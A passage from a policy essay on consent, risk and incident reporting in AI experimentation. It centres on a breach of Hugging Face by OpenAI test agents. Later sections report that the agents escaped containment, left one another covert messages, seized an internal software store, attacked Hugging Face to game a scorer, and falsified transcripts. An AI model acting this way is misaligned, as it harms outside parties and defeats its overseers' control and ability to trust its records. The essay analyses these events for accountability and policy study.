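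People know about these trials because something went wrong, so the trials can't show how often testing harms outsiders. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these incidents itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations. Estimating the risk of a single test would also require the number of tests that went as planned.

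AI companies seem to disclose breakouts late. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that OpenAI and other AI firms often disclosed them weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards openness even when it wasn't sure that an incident mattered. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, some by independent reviewers. He also said that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair objection to suing only one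 company, but it strengthens the first premise, because outsiders then face the same risk from several developers.

Public releases can hurt outsiders too. According to CNA, people who say ChatGPT's actions harmed them have filed more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened the chatbot's safeguards. If the plaintiffs are right about the cause, victims could not have protected themselves by refusing to use a chatbot. The first premise is therefore true of some trials but not of closed tests, so the argument doesn't apply to AI experiments in general.

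### Why nobody can ask everyone

A driver puts every pedestrian on her route at some risk without asking them. If each pedestrian could veto this, nobody could drive. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, and it gets worse as the number of people grows. Suppose a project exposes ten million people to a risk, and each independently has a 99.9999 percent chance of agreeing to it. The chance that they all agree is about one in 22,000.

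The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that informed consent is hard to apply to public risks because the idea developed in medicine. A patient can refuse an operation without deciding for anyone else, whereas a resident who could veto a chemical plant would decide for the whole town.

This objection does not defeat the second premise, which requires a justification that people could accept, not everybody's actual agreement. But anyone who relies on the premise then has to explain what would make a risk acceptable to a person who never agreed to it.

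Robert Nozick, a libertarian who believed in very strong individual rights, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether imposing a risk on someone violates their rights. If even a tiny chance of injury did, people would be free to do almost nothing. He considered letting people impose risks as long as they compensate anyone they injure. This works tolerably well for driving, where compulsory insurance pays for many injuries. It would also cover much of what happened to Hugging Face, since OpenAI could pay for the investigation and the repairs.

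Nozick saw several problems with this solution. No payment can compensate a person for her own death, and compensation for the injured leaves out other people who are frightened. With AI, those people may also spend money on protecting themselves, which is the cost Bonta complains about. A developer who intrudes first and pays later also keeps all the gain that remains after compensation. Suppose a test on a company's live servers is worth $5 million to the developer and costs the company $1 million. Full compensation leaves the company where it started and the developer $4 million better off. If the developer had asked first, the company could have refused, or demanded $3 million.

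Nozick also asked whether people may risk harming others when they couldn't afford to compensate them. He found it hard to say yes, but he saw that banning all such risks would leave little freedom.

California's lawsuit would do little to compensate anyone in Nozick's sense. The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from its alleged misconduct and pay penalties of up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. Such penalties go to public funds. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties could reach $400,000, though it might count violations differently.

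Hansson proposed a different answer in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and that this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, since most people travel by road and everybody eats food delivered by lorry. AI tests fit less well, because a benefit can excuse a risk only if it depends on that risk. Hugging Face's business depends on AI, so it gains a great deal from other companies' experiments, but it would gain just as much if those companies kept their experiments contained.

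Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. James Lenman, in *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008), applies this to risk by asking what someone could say to each person she endangers. She must have a good enough reason for acting and have taken reasonable care to avoid harming anyone.

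Challenge studies, in which medical researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, give some idea of what reasonable care involves. Sen and colleagues list the precautions that ethicists expect, including using the lowest dose that works and monitoring volunteers so that the infection doesn't spread to anyone else. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If he proves this, OpenAI fails Lenman's test, however useful the results were.

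Johann Frick defends a more permissive version in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He judges risks by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a lasting disability. The other has a 999 in 1,000 chance of protecting each child completely, and otherwise fails. About a thousand children will die if doctors use the second vaccine, but it gives every child the better prospect, so Frick would use it.

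By the same reasoning, a chatbot with 100 million users and a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming each user may be acceptable if it benefits each of them enough, even though it will probably harm about 100. Other contractualists object that those 100 people will have a serious complaint, which shouldn't count for less just because nobody can name them yet.

Frick adds a restriction that is especially important for experiments. Every stage of a risky policy must be justifiable to each person at the time, given what people know by then. A lottery that picked a few citizens for forced and fatal medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects beforehand, because everyone would gain from the cures. But once someone has been picked, nobody can justify the experiment to her. A developer is in a similar position when a test begins to affect a particular outsider. Before the test,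 it can point to a small risk spread over millions of computer owners. Once it has reason to believe that its agents are inside one company's servers, it has to justify to that company any decision to continue the test.

### Who judges the justification

These theories do not settle who should apply them. A developer could work through Lenman's questions alone, correctly conclude that a trial was acceptable and run it without answering to anybody. If the third premise rules this out, it is false. A weaker and more plausible claim is that people could reasonably reject a rule that made developers the sole judges of risks from which they profit. Even an honest developer tends to underestimate a danger that would hold up its product.

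Real developers do answer to somebody. Bonta holds an elected office and can take OpenAI to court. But he says the company gave his investigators little beyond published material and redacted messages, while Pusateri says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. If Bonta is right, a forum in Bovens's sense existed but did not get the account it needed. Existing law may also be hard to apply. Privacy International explains that Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access an offence where the person knows it is unauthorised. Prosecutors would struggle to prove this if a developer didn't know what its agents were doing.

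When a trial exposes millions of people to risk, a democratic decision can stand in for individual consent. Legislatures allow cars on the roads without every pedestrian's agreement, but adult pedestrians can vote and campaign for lower speed limits. Under Van de Poel's framework for experimental technology, democratically legitimate bodies should also approve an experiment, and the people exposed should have influence over how engineers run and stop it.

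On this view, political contestation helps make the risk acceptable. A vote binds the losing side because its members had a chance to argue against the proposal and can try again later. If opponents kept quiet to save engineers' time, developers might get faster trials but could no longer claim that the public had agreed to them.

The democratic answer has gaps: Medicare patients in Australia have no vote in California or Washington, a majority can push the risks onto a minority, and legislators have never voted on most AI trials. As developers can point out, elected governments know about AI development and have chosen to permit it, and President Trump has openly promised to continue permitting it. But that permission doesn't cover entering another company's servers.

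The conclusion that a trial wrongs people even when nothing happens to them needs a separate defence. Suppose agents that escaped from a test could have destroyed a hospital's records but didn't, and the hospital never finds out. It is hard to say what its patients have lost. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk takes away some of a person's safe options, much as a trap hidden on a path does even if she never steps on it.

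Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm, in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), explain the wrong in terms of power. Someone who can endanger others whenever he likes, without having to answer to them, dominates them even if he is careful. This explanation suits the consent argument better because it makes the missing accountability part of the wrong. It also suggests that a developer could remedy the wrong without abandoning the trial, by submitting to a body with the power to stop it. Readers who think that wronging a person requires making her worse off will reject both explanations, but they can still call the trial reckless, as the law does with a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone.

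### From the paying user to the whole population

A chatbot user has accepted the company's terms, benefits from the service and can close her account. She has consented to more than most people in the dispute have, but her consent means little if she doesn't know what the company is testing. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether emotions spread between them. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and the journal that published the study later expressed concern about this.

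AI companies have done similar things. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that Anthropic quietly weakened its model Claude Fable 5 when customers used it to build AI software or hardware. Anthropic's stated reason was to keep rivals and foreign adversaries from using the model to improve their own. After protests, the company agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model.

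Anthropic took more care with a pilot in which outside researchers ran analyses on user conversations. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, each had about 250,000 conversations to analyse. The researchers first practised on a public dataset, and Anthropic says its legal and privacy staff then reviewed their plans. Anthropic excluded conversations from team and enterprise customers, so the data came from individual users, who have the least power to negotiate. McKee notes that a company has far greater legal and public-relations resources than the people it studies. The complaint in The New Republic's headline therefore has some merit, although customers can stop using the service.

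Passers-by have not consented to the risks a robotaxi imposes on them. On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber's safety procedures. Herzberg could have avoided the trial only by staying off the roads. Still, passers-by can see the car, public officials allowed it on the road, and insurance can pay for many injuries.

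The pedestrian may be safer with driverless cars on the road. In a study by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving and found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. If independent researchers confirm this, the service reduces a risk she already faced, and Hansson's condition is easy to meet. Developers of an early trial can't offer her that assurance because they don't yet have the data.

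The owner of a breached system gains nothing from the breach and can't foresee it, but can prove a loss and demand compensation once they know who caused it. Prompt notice therefore matters more to the owner than to the other people compared here. A company that learns of an intrusion on the first day can change its passwords before anyone uses them again.

Nobody can withdraw from a catastrophic risk, and if the worst happened, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. According to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everybody within a decade at above 10 percent. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

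La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, said that if AI labs build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes, the chance of an AI takeover is comparable to a coin toss. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 percent over three years. These are personal judgments, and many experts think the danger is far smaller. But a developer who believes she is imposing a 10 percent risk of death on everyone owes them an extremely good justification, even if her estimate is wrong.

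Frick's method makes such a risk hard to defend. A dying patient might accept a 10 percent chance of catastrophe for a possible cure, while a healthy twenty-year-old probably wouldn't, yet both face the same risk. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic, in its preliminary prospectus of 26 October 2026, acknowledged that catastrophic or existential harm was possible and that its safety measures might not be enough. An investor who dislikes that risk can decline to buy the shares, but everyone else faces the same danger without that choice.

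Developers often defend continuing their work by saying that their rivals would build the same systems if they stopped. If so, no company acting alone can remove the risk, and only a rule that binds all of them would work, which is a reason to settle the matter politically. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio has appealed to companies, governments and AI lab employees to end the development of ever more capable systems.

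Anthropic is promoting a bill that would have regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. A threshold for blocking a release doesn't excuse deaths below it, so Zeteo is unfair to treat this one as permission to kill up to 50. But the number does affect how much risk strangers will bear, and a legislature has a better claim than a company to choose it.

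### Harm from waiting

Defenders of fast experimentation can use the second premise against their critics. A patient who dies a year before an AI-designed drug becomes available never agreed to wait for it, and a pedestrian killed by a drunk driver in a city that kept robotaxis out never agreed to their exclusion. A ban also stops a willing developer from supplying a willing customer, which goes beyond failing to help. Its supporters therefore owe a justification to everyone it makes worse off. Nozick accepted a version of this argument, and held that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety should compensate those the ban disadvantages.

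Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, wants companies to prove to an independent authority that a model does more good than harm before they release it. In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he compares the current approach to the handling of thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects and whose victims could only sue afterwards. But waiting for proof can also harm people. The US Congress adopted stricter drug rules in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster, and the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that they had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and left patients worse off overall. Other economists dispute how much of the fall the rules caused.

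The argument that delay also harms people is persuasive for a product with known benefits and modest risks. If Waymo's figures are right, officials who keep its cars out owe an explanation to the people human drivers will injure in the meantime. The argument is weaker when nobody knows whether a product helps, because the victims of delay are then as hypothetical as the victims of release. It does almost nothing to justify what happened to Hugging Face. OpenAI can fairly say that testing a model's dangerous abilities before release protects the public, but the test would have provided the same protection if the agents had stayed inside the test environment.

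The value of speed doesn't excuse a developer for being late to tell people that its agents have entered their systems. Once it knows, it can email the owners without delaying research into cures. Sending the email may be embarrassing, which is a good reason not to let the developer choose when to do it.

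## Whether outside scrutiny helps or hinders learning from failure

A developer that expects outsiders to question its failures has a reason to find and correct them early, but also a reason to hide them. Which it does depends largely on how much admitting a failure would hurt it compared with being caught hiding one.

Suppose a company finds a fault in its AI system and would lose $10 million of business by admitting it. If the company hides the fault and is found out, it loses the same $10 million and pays a $10 million penalty for the concealment. Hiding the fault then costs less on average than admitting it if the chance of discovery is below 50 percent. Raising the penalty to $40 million lowers that threshold to 20 percent. But if public anger doubles the loss from the fault itself to $20 million and the penalty stays at $10 million, the threshold rises to 67 percent. People who want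 companies to be candid should therefore punish honest failure mildly, punish concealment harshly, and make discovery more likely.

This calculation leaves out companies that don't look for faults. A company can't conceal a fault it hasn't found, so a harsh penalty for concealment may lead it to monitor its systems less. The same problem arises inside the company when an engineer notices something odd and has to decide whether to tell her manager.

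### Dispute as a source of knowledge

Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of technology and society, argued in *Controversies as Informal Technology Assessment* (1986) that public disputes do some of the work governments assign to expert assessors. Opponents of a project look for effects that its promoters overlooked. The promoters have to collect new evidence to answer them, and both sides state their claims more precisely. For example, a developer may tell a town how much water its data centre will use in an average year. If residents ask about the hottest week of August, when the town's supply is low, the developer's engineers have to work out a more useful figure. People learn much less from a dispute if the two sides repeat themselves instead of answering each other.

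The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that nobody can think through every consequence of a policy, but that a consequence one group neglects is often another group's main concern. In *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965) he used the term "partisan mutual adjustment" for the process in which each group defends its own interests and adapts to what the others do. Together, rival groups may notice more than any one of them, or a single careful planner, would alone.

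This works only if every important interest has a capable defender. Lindblom admitted that some don't, and in *Politics and Markets* (1977) he argued that business has a privileged position because governments depend on it for jobs and investment. Taxi drivers in Boston had representatives who could speak at a hearing on robotaxis, but the people a chatbot will mislead next year can't organise because nobody knows yet who they are.

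The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats democracy as a way of detecting errors. In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), she builds on John Dewey's view that policies are experiments, and argues that officials learn when a policy has failed through elections, petitions, protests and a free press. She uses community groups that managed forests in India and Nepal to show that excluding people from a decision also excludes what they know. Women collected most of the firewood and fodder, but men dominated the groups and made rules without learning what the women knew about the forest. Anderson values dissent after a vote as well as before it, because the losing side keeps looking for signs that the majority was wrong.

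Her argument is persuasive when people can tell what has harmed them. A job applicant may never learn that a faulty AI system rejected her application, and even if she did, she could not tell from one rejection that it treated women like her worse than other applicants. To find that out, somebody has to test the system on many people and compare the results.

### An audit the companies had not requested

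Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran such a test on the face-analysis software of 2017 and published it the next year as *Gender Shades*. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labeled the faces by gender and skin type. They then had software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, classify each person's gender. The programs were wrong at most 0.8 percent of the time on lighter-skinned men, but between a fifth and a third of the time on darker-skinned women.

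Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before making them public. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, adding Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
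| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit all improved greatly, while the two it had not named still made the kind of errors the others had made a year earlier. The named companies' error rates across the whole set of photographs also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Public criticism very probably caused much of their improvement, because all five companies had access to the same research advances.

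The comparison is not a controlled experiment, however, because Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose the first three companies at random, and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017. A company could also have improved on this type of photograph without doing as well on blurred pictures from a street camera. Amazon objected that Raji and Buolamwini had used an outdated version of its software, and that guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying them. Each objection suggested another test, which is the kind of exchange Rip described.

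The companies could not have hidden this fault for long, because any customer could send photographs to the software and count the mistakes, but outside scrutiny is harder when the developer holds the evidence.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

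Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and that officials learned about the dragging only later, from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

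Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video. Staff who knew about the dragging had relied on the video to show it and never mentioned it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive officials. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service a month later.

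This case can support the view that political conflict discourages candour. City officials had opposed the expansion of robotaxis that summer, and Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that their car had caused the first collision. Those reports were wrong, but the effort to correct them drew attention away from the part of the accident that was the fault of Cruise's software.

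The case also supports outside scrutiny with real powers. Officials learned what Cruise had omitted because more than one agency was asking questions, and they could keep the cars off the road until they knew more. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so they would stay put after a similar crash. Its engineers might have made that correction without publicity, since they knew about the dragging from the start. But until the dragging was disclosed, regulators could not judge whether the other cars were safe, and rival companies could not check their own software for the same fault.

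### Judging the decision or its result

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the psychology research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that having to justify a judgement improves people's thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached a decision than in its result.

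Other arrangements work less well and can make matters worse. People who know what their audience thinks tend to tell it what it wants to hear. People who have already committed themselves to a decision look for reasons why they were right. A developer called before a hostile legislature after a failed release faces both problems, because its executives know what the committee wants and can no longer change the decision.

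In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had business students choose a product to support, told them it was selling badly, and asked them to decide how much more to spend on it. Students who expected to be judged on the quality of their decision-making were less inclined to spend more on the failing product than those who expected to be judged on the result. An AI team judged on results may likewise keep a bad pilot running in the hope that it will eventually look like a success.

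Later work by Tetlock and others complicates the advice. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy became more accurate than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap widened over time. Those held accountable for their reasoning were better at passing on useful knowledge to others. Combining the two kept some of both benefits.

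Judging people by results therefore works when they get results often and can learn from them. A chatbot team gets thousands of results a day, and a regulator who checks only whether it filled in the right forms may reward paperwork. A team that tests whether an AI system could help someone attack a power grid may never see the outcome it is trying to prevent. An outside judge then has to examine the team's methods, such as whether the team decided beforehand what would make it stop.

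### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA.

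Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can send NASA a description of what went wrong. The form has a strip with the sender's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may phone the sender for more information, and then return the strip as proof of the report. They remove other identifying details, warn the FAA and airlines about urgent hazards, and put some reports in a public database. The FAA's rules forbid it to use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime.

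A pilot who reports a violation to NASA also gets limited immunity. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source, such as radar. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she sent the report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent, as when a pilot misreads an altitude, and must not have involved a crime (such as flying drunk), an accident or a lack of competence.

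NASA has received more than two million reports under this scheme and issued thousands of safety alerts. The reports can't show how common a hazard is because reporting is voluntary, and a rise may mean more danger or more willingness to report. Commercial flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and air traffic control also contributed, so nobody can say how many lives the scheme has saved. It does show that many experts will describe their own mistakes if reporting them brings protection.

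Confidentiality would be harder to keep in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so an anonymous report could have come from any of them. Only a few companies train the most powerful models, and a report of more than a thousand agents leaving one another messages would point to OpenAI even if it left out the company's name.

### What AI laws require after an incident

Laws on advanced AI now require companies to report some incidents to governments. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which also require companies to publish safety plans. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for AI used in high-risk settings such as hiring, but the EU has postponed the high-risk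 rules.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How soon | What gets published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymised report, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A yearly report by that office |
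| EU AI Act, most capable models | Providers | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish individual reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Providers | National authorities | At most 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish individual reports |

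The deadlines differ a good deal, but the definition of an incident matters more. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that SB 53 counts a developer's loss of control over a model if it results in death or bodily injury. The law also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls may also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and there is evidence that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

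The largest known escape of AI agents, the Hugging Face breach, led to no compulsory report in California. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His office added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The EU's voluntary code, which OpenAI signed, is broader and gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models. But the AI Act exempts some pre-release research and testing, so it is unclear how far the code would apply to an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to sell.

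SB 53 collects less useful reports of failure than aviation does. Pilots mostly report near misses, which are common and kill no one. The California law mainly requires reports of events so serious that the public would probably hear about them anyway. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes events that could have caused harm. That would let officials learn about a dangerous fault before anyone is hurt, though they would have to sort through many trivial reports.

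SB 53 keeps reports confidential by exempting them from the state's Public Records Act, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The yearly summary may show how often models act without human direction, but Johnson (2025) notes that it won't identify the models. This makes it easier for a company to be candid, but customers can't use the report to avoid an unsafe product, and voters can't hold the company responsible.

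The incentive to report is weaker than in aviation. A pilot who reports gains protection from a fine or suspension, whereas a company that reports mainly avoids the penalty for not reporting, which is at most $1 million per violation. If a company thinks officials have a 30 percent chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected fine is at most $300,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI or Anthropic. The company may worry more about damage to its reputation. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

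### Two reports on the Hugging Face breach

Aviation combines confidential reports with public investigations of accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, can demand records and decides for itself what to investigate. It publishes its findings but can't fine anyone or order changes, and by law its conclusions about an accident's cause can't be used in lawsuits for damages. The AI industry has no such investigator. Public knowledge of the Hugging Face breach comes largely from the two companies involved and from researchers whom OpenAI invited in.

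OpenAI published its account on 26 August 2026. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had requested the outside review.

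The warnings began more than six weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI, by 26 May agents in training had used Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. When the store crashed a week later, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents built a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

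Fear of blame does not obviously explain these mistakes. In OpenAI's account, nobody hid anything; staff treated each event as a technical fault and repaired it, and the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what the message board meant. An outsider might have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated were talking to one another. But the account of how staff behaved is OpenAI's own, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine it.

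Publicity helped OpenAI identify the attacker. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had saved. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the attack, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI might have worked this out anyway, but the announcement gave it something to compare its findings with.

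The outside investigators had unusually good access to the agents' records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke with nine of its researchers and received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them for the assessment, but it let them use its models for free in the analysis.

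At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. For their third visit, they received a larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This was a good check, because a company that controls the evidence can mislead investigators by choosing which parts to show them.

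Wijk and colleagues had no access to the experimental model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, and they could not collect data directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the breach, its internal investigation or its planned corrections. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and they made edits in response to its comments on emphasis and tone. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

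The more than one thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, were also too much for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining attackers. The investigators found that the model made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

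The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier described a fuller investigation, which could take weeks or months. It would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's corrections would work. The August review did neither. Its outside investigators examined the agents, while OpenAI investigated itself. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the review was good work but covered little of OpenAI's organisational failures.

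Even this limited review produced useful knowledge. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers to their test, as many people had assumed. Within hours of starting their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any they had not obtained in the intended way. Storing the answers more securely would therefore not have removed the motive. Many agents had started to cheat after receiving tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so developers have a practical reason to check their tests for such tasks.

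The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, mostly in small trials of a technique for fooling the scorer. This finding came out sixteen days after Snow said that the breach did not meet California's threshold. It may not change that conclusion, because the falsification was aimed at a scoring program rather than OpenAI's staff. But a state official could hardly consider the question without the evidence, which the company held at the time.

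OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and expects them to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The changes did not prevent the 20 September escape that preceded OpenAI's second pause.

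California Governor Gavin Newsom responded too, ordering state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend compulsory reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and how to put outside safety evaluators inside AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed laws establishing a framework for independent AI audits and a register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) likewise want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

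Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself has asked the state to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software store in June, the kind of near miss that a pilot would report to NASA. OpenAI also proposed stronger protection for a developer's internal systems, but that would not let rival companies learn what went wrong.

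## How fast to experiment when harm is uncertain

Even a developer that reports every failure has to decide how many people to expose before anyone knows whether a system is harmful. Economists treat this as a problem about when information arrives. Waiting lets people avoid the harm while giving up little if they will find out about it anyway as time passes. But if they can find out only by using the system, waiting just postpones the benefits. Economists reach different conclusions about the right speed mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out, and about whether people can stop using a system once they know it is harmful.

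### Information that arrives with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have damaging uses in many sectors, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back. One of their examples is schools, where teachers may find it impossible to remove language models even after learning that the models harm pupils.

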